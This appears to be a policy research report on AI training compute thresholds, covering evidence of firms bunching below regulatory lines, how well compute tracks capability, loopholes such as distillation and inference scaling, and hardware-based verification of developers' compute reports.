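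Some of the changes that kept companies small were substantial. Exempt companies with a float of at least $45 million cut investment by 3.3% of their total assets relative to smaller exempt companies, and were more likely to pay cash out to shareholders.

Other changes were temporary. The rule measured float on one day a year, at the end of the second fiscal quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies released relatively more bad news, which tends to lower the share price, though this result rests on only 175 observations. They were also less likely to report an increase in earnings, and their earnings tended to recover in the following quarter. *A study of firms surrounding the threshold of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Compliance* found similar temporary falls in market value. It also found that avoidance was more likely at firms with powerful chief executives, which suggests that some managers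 were protecting themselves as well as their shareholders. A compute threshold is less open to such timing, because training compute is a running total and cannot fall.

Dharmapala applied the bunching method to the same threshold and found a smaller effect. There was no detectable bunching from 1993 to 2002. From 2003 to 2015, companies reported 1,272 floats between $66 million and $75 million, compared with a predicted 1,121, an excess of 151, or about 13%. About 125 observations were expected for each $1 million of float in this range, so the excess implies that companies were willing to reduce their float by only about $1.2 million to stay exempt. Nearly all the bunching occurred before 2010.

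Dharmapala takes this as a reason to doubt that the rule was very burdensome. But a company cannot fully control its share price, so some may have wanted to stay below the threshold and failed. Modest bunching is therefore compatible with Iliev's finding of high costs.

### Banks and the $10 billion line

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added several requirements for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets. These include examinations by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, annual stress tests and a cap on the fees banks collect from card payments, according to Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016).

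Banks responded strongly, bunching just below the $10 billion threshold. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found 109 banks with $10–11 billion in assets for every 100 with $9–10 billion before the Act, and only 42 afterwards. It found no such change at $20 billion or $40 billion, where no new rules began. It also found less bunching after Congress relaxed the rules in 2018. Regulators dropped the Act's $50 billion threshold in 2019 and introduced new ones at $100 billion and $250 billion. Bunching then decreased below $50 billion and appeared below the new thresholds, which is good evidence that the rules cause it.

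The rules that prompted this response cost banks little. Alvero and colleagues estimate that crossing $10 billion in assets cost a bank 0.41% of its annual profits. A typical bank of that size earned about $160 million a year, so the cost was roughly $660,000. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher. Alvero and colleagues suspect that some banks exaggerated to win looser rules.

A small compliance cost can lead many banks to bunch just below a size threshold, because a bank slightly below its ideal size is almost as profitable as one at that size. In Alvero and colleagues' model, a bank that would otherwise have about $11 billion in assets gives up about 0.4% of its profits by shrinking to $10 billion. That loss roughly equals the cost of the rules, so the bank is indifferent between shrinking and complying. A bank that would otherwise have $20 billion would lose far more by shrinking,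 so it accepts the rules.

Most banks near the $10 billion threshold eventually crossed it. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) covers 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion at some point before 2015. Only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks slowed their growth as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits, and then often crossed it by buying another bank. Once a bank has to pay for the new requirements, it has reason to become large enough to spread the cost.

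Researchers disagree about how the slowdown affected lending. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their loans more slowly, while Ballew and colleagues found that the slowdown mainly affected their investments in securities.

### Penalties and compliance

The firms in these studies mostly avoided rules by legal means. Research on punishment is more relevant to deterring firms from breaking rules that already apply to them.

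The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed that research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment does. Becker's condition gives the two equal weight, so it probably overrates large fines. However, most of Nagin's evidence concerns policing and prison sentences, and companies may weigh risks and penalties more deliberately than individual offenders do.

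*What Works? A Systematic Review of Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, found mixed evidence for any single measure, such as a new law or a penalty. Combinations of measures had the most consistent effect, and regular inspections seemed to help when regulators also educated or cooperated with the industry. The review covered many kinds of corporate offence, so an AI regulator can't use it to predict the size of an effect.

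### Looking for bunching in AI models

No published study appears to have tested whether developers bunch below a training compute threshold. The EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold would be the obvious one to study.

There are still too few models to detect a modest excess just below a compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and only two exceeded 10^26. If a smooth curve predicted ten models just below the threshold, the 13% excess that Dharmapala found for American companies would add about one more, which nobody could distinguish from chance. The small sample may soon be less of a problem, since *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

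Secrecy is harder to overcome. According to *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), the developers of most well-known commercial models do not disclose their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP might appear anywhere between 4 × 10^24 and 1.6 × 10^25, on either side of the 10^25 threshold. Even if many developers stopped just below the threshold, errors of that size would spread out the estimates and hide the cluster.

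A proper test would need each model's exact training compute, including fine-tuning, counted the same way for every developer. It would also need data on models from both sides of the threshold. Notifications to the European Commission would not be enough, because developers below the threshold do not have to file them. Training dates matter too, because frontier training runs grow every year, so a curve based on models from before the law would not predict how many to expect afterwards. Developers that do not sell in Europe could serve as a comparison group if they also disclosed their figures.

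Exact figures might still conceal some avoidance, because a developer can change what it counts as well as what it trains. Dharmapala describes research by Feng Gao finding that companies facing higher Sarbanes-Oxley costs classified more of their shares as insider-owned, which reduced their reported float. An AI developer might similarly leave out the compute it used to generate artificial training data.

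### From avoidance to harm

Firms may stay below a regulatory line without making the public any safer. Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to make company accounts more reliable, and researchers disagree about whether the auditor's check did so. McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) studied companies near the threshold from 2004 to 2015. They found that companies subject to the check paid about 50% more in audit fees, but found no evidence that their accounts were more reliable. Other research, on the first two years of Section 404, found that earnings reports improved more at companies that had to comply than at exempt ones.

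Avoidance can also create new risks. Ballew and colleagues found that when banks sped up their growth through acquisitions, they bought larger and riskier banks. An AI developer could likewise offset a smaller training run with better algorithms, producing an equally dangerous model that falls outside the rules.

The largest AI developers also differ from most of the firms in these studies because their biggest training runs are well above 10^25 FLOP. They resemble the $20 billion bank more than the $11 billion one. They would have to give up a great deal to get below the threshold, probably much more than complying with the EU's duties costs them. Developers only slightly above the threshold have more reason to train a smaller model.

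The studies also measure average responses across hundreds or thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models. A regulator can infer little from an average about what any one of those companies will do, particularly if its executives expect that having a larger model will determine who leads the industry.

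## Statistical studies: how well training compute tracks capability

A developer that trains a smaller model to stay under a compute threshold reduces the danger only if less compute means a less capable model. Researchers can test this by comparing many models' training compute with their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Compute and capability rise together, but the relationship is much weaker between models from different years or companies, which are the models a regulator has to compare.

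### The dispute in 2024

Heim and Koessler base their case for compute thresholds on scaling laws, the finding that a model gets steadily better at predicting text as training compute increases. Models that predict text better tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them.

None of these links is exact, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between compute and prediction, between prediction and capability, and between capability and risk. If the errors at each step are unrelated, compute and risk correlate at only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

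They still recommend compute as a first filter, followed by tests of the models it catches. A developer using a given set of methods can't cut compute without weakening the model, but it might deliberately lower a benchmark score without losing much. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that obvious alternatives, such as a model's cost or number of users, correlate even less with performance.

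In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail". Better data and training methods were letting small models beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM 176B with only 4.5% as many parameters. Hooker also pointed out that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Hooker led the research lab at Cohere, an AI developer that made the same case to policymakers in *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), warning that developers might game a threshold instead of reducing risk.

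Hooker's examples are weaker than they look because they compare parameter counts, and compute also depends on the amount of training data. By the formula given earlier, a model with 8 billion parameters uses as much compute as one with 180 billion if its developer trains it on 22.5 times as many tokens. The examples also mix models built with different methods, while Heim and Koessler's claim is about a developer whose methods stay the same. This distinction doesn't help justify a fixed threshold, though, because such a threshold applies to every developer and stays in force as methods improve.

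### How fast the same capability gets cheaper

The dispute therefore depends largely on algorithmic efficiency. Researchers usually measure it as the yearly reduction in compute needed to reach a given capability, and their estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known estimate of how quickly the compute needed for a given result falls. It draws on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 showing how well language models predicted two standard collections of text. The compute needed halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), roughly a threefold fall each year. The paper also found that growth in compute had contributed more to progress than better algorithms had, which supports Heim and Koessler.

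A later study gave a figure of six. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 of them into a single scale covering 179 models. They work at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and at Google DeepMind, which funded the study. They assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the gain from extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the different sizes within each generation in the same way. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of

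e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50.

Aaron Scher, a MIRI researcher, got much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He used compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a company whose index averages ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with record-low compute, to measure how fast the compute needed was falling. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average using his own weights was about 60-fold.

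The gap exists partly because the studies measure different things. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run, and ends in 2023, before developers began spending heavily on later stages that teach models to reason. Scher includes those stages and also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute is needed to match an existing capability. Catching up is often easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

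The other reason is a shortage of data. Scher's individual lines imply that the compute needed falls by anywhere from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a more extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

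In the comments on Scher's post, a critic argued that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks. But when asked for an estimate, the critic guessed that matching a particular DeepSeek model from a year earlier would take about 13 times less compute by September 2026, which Scher also thought quite likely.

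Scher's overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Epoch AI's article gives a guess of tenfold, with an interval from 2 to 50. Others give lower figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put it at about fourfold in 2025. A rate of at least threefold seems likely, but nobody has good grounds for choosing a precise number.

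### What this does to a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in 12 / log10(r) months. The table applies this to a capability that initially requires 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months to fall tenfold | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 6-fold | 15 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
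| 16-fold | 10 | 3.9 × 10^22 |
| 60-fold | 7 | 2.8 × 10^21 |

Even at the slowest rate, a developer could reach the same capability two years later with about a ninth of the compute. Catch-up progress is the relevant measure for a threshold aimed at a particular danger, because the threshold stops working once anyone can produce that danger with less compute than the threshold sets.

The lower rows of the table are the least reliable, because efficiency gains may shrink as training runs get smaller. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares modern transformers, the standard design for language models, with the older designs they replaced. At 10^15 FLOP, all the improvements it tested together gave an efficiency gain of only about eightfold. Epoch AI's summary of the results puts the gain at more than 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, but that figure is very uncertain because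 it is extrapolated from experiments no larger than 10^18 FLOP. If this pattern holds, small developers benefit much less from new methods than large ones, and the compute needed for a dangerous capability won't keep falling sixtyfold a year.

The same study finds that progress comes in bursts. At the amounts of compute used in 2023, the move to transformers accounted for 72% of the measured improvement on a logarithmic scale. A regulator that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year would probably lower it too fast between breakthroughs and too slowly after one.

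Heim and Koessler discuss a more refined alternative called effective compute, which multiplies actual compute by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. It should track capability better, but regulators would have to agree on the size of the gain. After two years, the threefold and sixtyfold estimates of annual gain imply thresholds that differ by a factor of 400.

Algorithmic progress would also weaken a treaty cap. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that with compute held constant, better methods and data would raise capability by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, compared with 0.55 for the actual frontier. At those rates, a cap on training runs would slow progress by a little under half, or by more if many of the gains appear only in runs larger than the cap allows.

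### Stronger models that used less compute

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest case of a leading developer getting more capability from less training compute. It scores 2.65 on Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely used less compute for GPT-5, because it chose a smaller model and put more effort into the stages after pre-training.

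With k at 0.168, raising GPT-4.5's score by 0.56 through compute alone would have taken about 28 times as much (e^(0.56 / 0.168)). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and that on this trend GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training. Josh You, an Epoch AI analyst quoted in the article, believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

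As GPT-5 shows, ranking models by training compute can put a company's weaker model above its stronger one. Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be temporary, so GPT-5 doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

DeepSeek's models show the same problem on either side of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. *How to update if pre-training is dead* gives those figures for a version of R1, the reasoning model built on V3. The usual formula gives

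6 × (37 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a third of the EU threshold. The same post estimates that this is 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5 used.

DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp used about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2025. Llama 3.1 405B, released 14 months earlier, used more than ten times as much compute and scored between 25 and 30 in Scher's data. The EU's threshold therefore covers only the much weaker model. The Commission could still cover the DeepSeek model under the AI Act's capability criterion, but it would have to find out about the model some other way.

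Llama and DeepSeek models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. Epoch AI tracks how far such models trail the best closed ones. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, it concludes that any frontier capability is likely to be "widely available and unrestricted in less than a year".

Whether a compute threshold covers developers who catch up later depends on how quickly the compute needed to match a model falls. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and an open-weight developer matches it a year later. If the compute needed has fallen threefold, the open model takes 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP and its developer must notify the Commission before selling it in Europe. If it has fallen sixfold, the open model takes 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. Missing the open model may matter more for misuse, because users can strip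 the safeguards from a downloaded model, while the company running a closed model can block harmful requests.

### Catching too many models

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year, including many far behind the frontier. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models fixed thresholds will cover. They assume that the total compute used for AI will grow about fourfold a year, and that developers will use 40% of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide that compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when the largest models used most of the training compute. They run the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

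| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP (median) | Models above 10^26 FLOP (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The earlier range of 103 to 306 models above 10^25 is the 90% interval for 2028, and the interval above 10^26 is 45 to 148. In 2024, when no released model had reached 10^26, Hooker worried that a threshold set too high would have no practical effect, but that worry quickly became outdated.

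Kumar and Manning checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they built the model with data from those same years and some intervals were very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the true count was 54. Their database also leaves out many lesser-known models, so their median forecasts are probably too low. On the other hand, the forecast counts models worldwide, including some that nobody will offer in Europe.

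Falling prices will bring smaller companies over the threshold too. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, excluding staff and experiments. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years, so the same run would cost about $3.5 million in 2026 and $1.8 million in 2028.

The EU could raise its threshold to spare these companies and let its staff focus on the most advanced models, but it would then miss more efficient models such as DeepSeek's. Lowering the threshold would catch those models but also many more harmless ones. Because better algorithms create reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold, no single compute figure can solve both problems.

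### Thresholds that follow the frontier

One response is a frontier-connected threshold, which covers any model trained with at least some fraction of the compute of the largest run so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator would look up the largest existing model every three months and apply its rules to new models trained with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this rule would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals that range from 6 to 35. Raising the cutoff to about a third would cut the median to between 6 and 8.

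Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run so far keeps the caseload steady, so a regulator can plan its staffing, and keeps small developers out of scope as computing gets cheaper. But the threshold can rise above models that are still dangerous. Suppose the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and tests find that models trained with 10^26 FLOP can help a novice make a biological weapon. If a company then trains a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The next developer to train a model with 10^26 FLOP would have no duties, although its model could give the same help.

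Hooker's proposal also has this weakness. It would replace the fixed number with a percentile of the models released each year, though Hooker would also combine compute with other measures in a risk index. A moving threshold makes most sense when society adapts to each new capability, for example when software companies fix the flaws that last year's models could find. It is harder to justify for biological weapons, where defences may take much longer to build.

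Frontier-connected thresholds also miss efficient models. If DeepSeek-V3 used a hundredth of GPT-4.5's compute, it would fall far below a threshold set at a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute.

### Danger and restraint

Benchmark scores are an indirect measure of danger. Ho, Denain and colleagues say their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A model could improve greatly at both without becoming much more useful to a terrorist. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can respond, and data on compute don't measure either.

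There is also no sign of a natural boundary at 10^25 FLOP. On Ho, Denain and colleagues' scale, capability rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. With a slope (k) of 0.168, a model trained with 10% more compute than the EU's threshold should score about 0.03 points higher than one trained with 10% less, a small fraction of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Particular abilities may appear more suddenly than the average score suggests, but researchers have a poor record of predicting when.

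These datasets also include only models that developers chose to train, so they can't be used to tell whether a threshold led anyone to hold back. Even a fall in compute is poor evidence of restraint. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than it used for GPT-4.5, for example, but it had found a more efficient way to build a better model.

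## Technical and legal studies: avoiding a line and detecting it

A training compute threshold counts only the arithmetic used to produce a model. Developers can also gain capability by letting a finished model compute for longer, training a new model on a stronger one's outputs, or building on an existing model. Researchers have estimated how much training compute these methods save and proposed legal changes to close the gaps. Most of these changes would make a threshold harder to interpret and give regulators more to check.

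### More compute after training

Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering, and they often do better when they work longer. A developer can also have a model produce many answers and pick the best one. Both methods use inference compute, and neither the EU's threshold nor the revoked US order counts the compute a finished model uses to answer customers.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of governing AI by training compute. Ord's rule of thumb amounts to

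E = T × m^0.7

where T is the model's training compute, m is the factor by which inference compute rises, and E is the training compute that would have given similar performance without the rise. If T is 10^24 FLOP and m is 10,000, E is about 6 × 10^26, which Ord rounds to 10^27. A model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold would then perform like one far above it.

Ord's caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more inference compute doesn't help. Someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Getting past the plateau takes substantial research, but that research is moving quickly. OpenAI showed its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model without performance levelling off.

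Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that, for most abilities, 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute replaces about a hundredfold increase in training compute before the gains plateau. In mathematics and coding, where a correct answer is easy to recognise, the saving in training compute can reach 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Ord's example therefore fits those two fields better than general ability. Inference scaling probably also matters more for cyberattacks than for biological weapons, because an attacker can test whether a program works.

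Whoever runs the model has to pay for the extra computation. Ord expects this to make downloaded models less useful to criminals, because they would no longer get the full capability for free. The expense is a strong barrier to large-scale use but does little to prevent a single important task. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that takes 10,000 times as much computation costs $100, which is a small sum for one important task but adds up quickly over many.

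Developers can also turn inference compute into a better model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero improved by running its network thousands of times to search many moves ahead, training the network to predict the search results, and repeating the cycle. After 40 days the network played at about the level of a human professional without any search. Ord thinks language models might improve similarly but says it is not at all clear that this would work.

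The EU would count the compute used in such a process, but Ord also reads the AI Act as requiring no oversight while a company keeps the model in-house. However, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions.

### Learning from an existing model

In distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar kinds of reuse can cut the compute needed for a given capability by up to about tenfold. The savings vary widely across the experiments they cite. In one comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, while another small model needed 50 times less.

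A distilled student model's compute total is lower because it leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and then a student with 5 × 10^24. The student may come close to the teacher's ability, but its training compute is half the EU's threshold.

A developer can train a student model on the outputs of another company's teacher model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with Chinese companies, says that Chinese labs have stayed close to the frontier partly through large-scale distillation of American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind the United States and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if its labs could not follow so closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, because followers also learn from published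 research, from what other labs' staff tell them and from methods that others have already shown to work.

A developer can also continue training an existing model, or enlarge it by adding untrained parameters and then training those. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a legal adjustment for each of these methods:

| Method | Estimated saving in training compute | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Not estimated | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
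| Distillation and other reuse | Up to about 10-fold | Cover the student if its teacher is covered, or lower the threshold tenfold |
| Enlarging a model | 20–76% | Lower the EU threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| More inference compute | About 100-fold, more for maths and coding | Take inference compute into account |

### Avoidance and ordinary engineering

Developers have good commercial reasons to use all of these methods. They fine-tune nearly every leading model to follow instructions, and they distil large models into small ones that are cheaper to run. Customers pay for longer reasoning because it gives better answers.

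A company that distils a model to save money produces the same model, with the same compute total, as one that does it to escape the law. The experiments behind the table show that developers can reach a capability with less compute, but not that any developer has done so because of a threshold. A law that punished only deliberate avoidance would require the regulator to prove a motive, which would be difficult because a developer could always offer an innocent one. It would also leave most of the danger unaddressed, since a capable model is just as dangerous if its developer never considered the threshold. The proposed remedies therefore apply whatever the developer intended.

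### What the remedies cost in clarity

One remedy is to count compute cumulatively across related models, as the AI Act already does for fine-tuning. This raises the question of how much further training makes someone responsible for a model's whole history. If every modified version of Llama 3.1 405B inherited the original's 4 × 10^25 FLOP, a student who fine-tuned the model over a weekend would exceed the EU's threshold. By the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models.

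The 15% rule is meant to separate such adjustments from retraining in disguise. Pistillo and Villalobos derive it from a scaling law in which a model's error in predicting text falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Cutting the error by 2%, about the smallest improvement that researchers can distinguish from noise, takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times as much compute, or 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%. For Llama 3.1 405B, fine-tuning would count only above about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which no student could afford.

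This rule is clear, but it measures whether a change is detectable rather than dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a fine-tuning method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. Someone who trained a model specifically on dangerous material might also need far less than 15%.

Another remedy is to treat a modified or distilled model as covered whenever the original was. This avoids arguments about exactly how much compute distillation saves, but the regulator has to know which model was the teacher. A company that distils its own model can disclose this, but one that copied a competitor's outputs without permission has a strong incentive to hide it. The law would also have to specify how much a model must learn from another before it counts as a student, because text written by chatbots is now common on the web and ends up in training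 data.

Lowering the threshold for particular methods reduces clarity more. Under the adjustments in the table, the EU would have one threshold for models trained from scratch, another for enlarged models and a third for distilled ones, and a developer who combined methods might not know which applied. Schelling's point about round numbers is a reason against such a system, because a limit based on a disputed estimate of compute savings is likely to be disputed too. Lower thresholds would also cover more developers. Pistillo and Villalobos thought this was manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but they noted that a team of only six people had made one well-known distilled model.

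Lawmakers can also add a second criterion. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have covered a newly trained model only if it used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that the cost condition would have raised the compute threshold over time. If 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million today and a dollar buys twice as much computation in about two years, a training run would then have to use more than 2 × 10^26 FLOP to be covered. This spares small companies as computing gets cheaper, but it also lets efficient models use more compute without being covered. The bill also relied on the developer's reasonable assessment of market prices, which is easier to dispute than a count of operations.

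To account for inference, Ord suggests keeping the 10^26 threshold and adding a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to use long reasoning. Nearly every leading model now fits that description, so the lower threshold would apply to most of them. Counting inference compute directly would be harder. Existing thresholds classify a model once, but the same model might fall below an inference threshold when it answers a simple question and exceed it when it spends a week on a hard one. Ord describes this approach as regulating dangerous uses instead of dangerous objects. A developer that sells access to its model could monitor use, but one that publishes its model could not know in advance whether anyone would exceed the threshold.

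### Checking what developers report

All of these rules depend on information that the developer holds. According to Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on developers' own compute figures, and none has an independent technical means of checking them. The paper rates 20 mechanisms that might help by how close they are to use:

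| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, physical inspection |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, checks on a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Meters inside chips, proof of how a model was trained, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several governments approve them cryptographically |

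The mechanisms regulators could use now work mainly when companies cooperate. Software that examines power use, network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator trying to disguise the training. Power monitoring alone can find a large computing site but can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

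Developers are also learning to train one model across several data centres, often for ordinary reasons such as a shortage of electricity at any one site. Rules designed for large, visible sites would then fail to capture the total compute used unless regulators could combine records from different places and operators.

A treaty needs stronger evidence, because a government would not accept a rival's word or the records of the rival's cloud companies. The mechanisms for supplying this evidence are the least developed. A meter inside a chip would count operations in a way the owner could not secretly alter. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are designed to help engineers find faults, not to withstand tampering. For proof of training, a developer would save copies of the model at intervals, and an inspector would rerun selected stretches of the training to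 confirm that each copy leads to the next. Researchers have not yet made this both secure and efficient.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip-based mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If work had started in 2026, the meters would become common sometime between about 2031 and 2034. Even if the compute needed for a given capability fell only threefold a year, it would fall about 400-fold in five and a half years, the shortest of these timelines, so a treaty could not simply adopt today's compute threshold and wait for the hardware. Chip production may also spread to more countries in the meantime, which would make it harder to get meters into every advanced chip.

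*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, is more optimistic. It concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would install special-purpose monitoring hardware there and build a jointly verified data centre to check the results without exposing secrets. Adding separate devices to existing sites is probably quicker than waiting for new chips to replace old ones. Ansari also argues that treaty hardware only has to reveal tampering, not prevent it, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

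Ansari's *Beyond Training* applies the same method to 20 mechanisms for governing finished models, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Fifteen of them build on technology that major providers already use commercially. They could help a company stop customers from misusing its service, though monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy more than recording a training run does. None is adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself, and a person who downloads a model can remove its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. The ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the 20 mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

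Studies of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible, how long it might take and roughly what it would cost. For example, checking chip locations by timing signals might cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. But these studies cannot show that Nvidia would add the feature, that the US government would require it or that the Chinese government would trust it. Similarly, engineers could probably build remote off-switches, but few governments would buy chips that a foreign power could turn off.

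### Limiting the share of compute spent on research

A different kind of threshold would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Dean and Larsen proposed a way to verify such a limit. This resource threshold would cover much of what a training threshold misses, including distillation, fine-tuning and experiments with new algorithms.

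In Dean and Larsen's example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The 66% starting point is realistic. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of the year, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. The match is only rough because those figures are in dollars and include research that Dean and Larsen might not count.

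The company would log every job on its chips, with the chip time, the person responsible and the model or data involved. It would convert time on different chips into a common unit. AI classifiers and human reviewers would decide which jobs counted as capabilities research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

It would also describe a random sample of the projects it had classified as something other than capabilities research, chosen in proportion to the compute they used. Dean and Larsen suggest a sample of 30. If a tenth of that compute actually went to capabilities research, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. The auditor would still have to recognise from the description that the project was misclassified.

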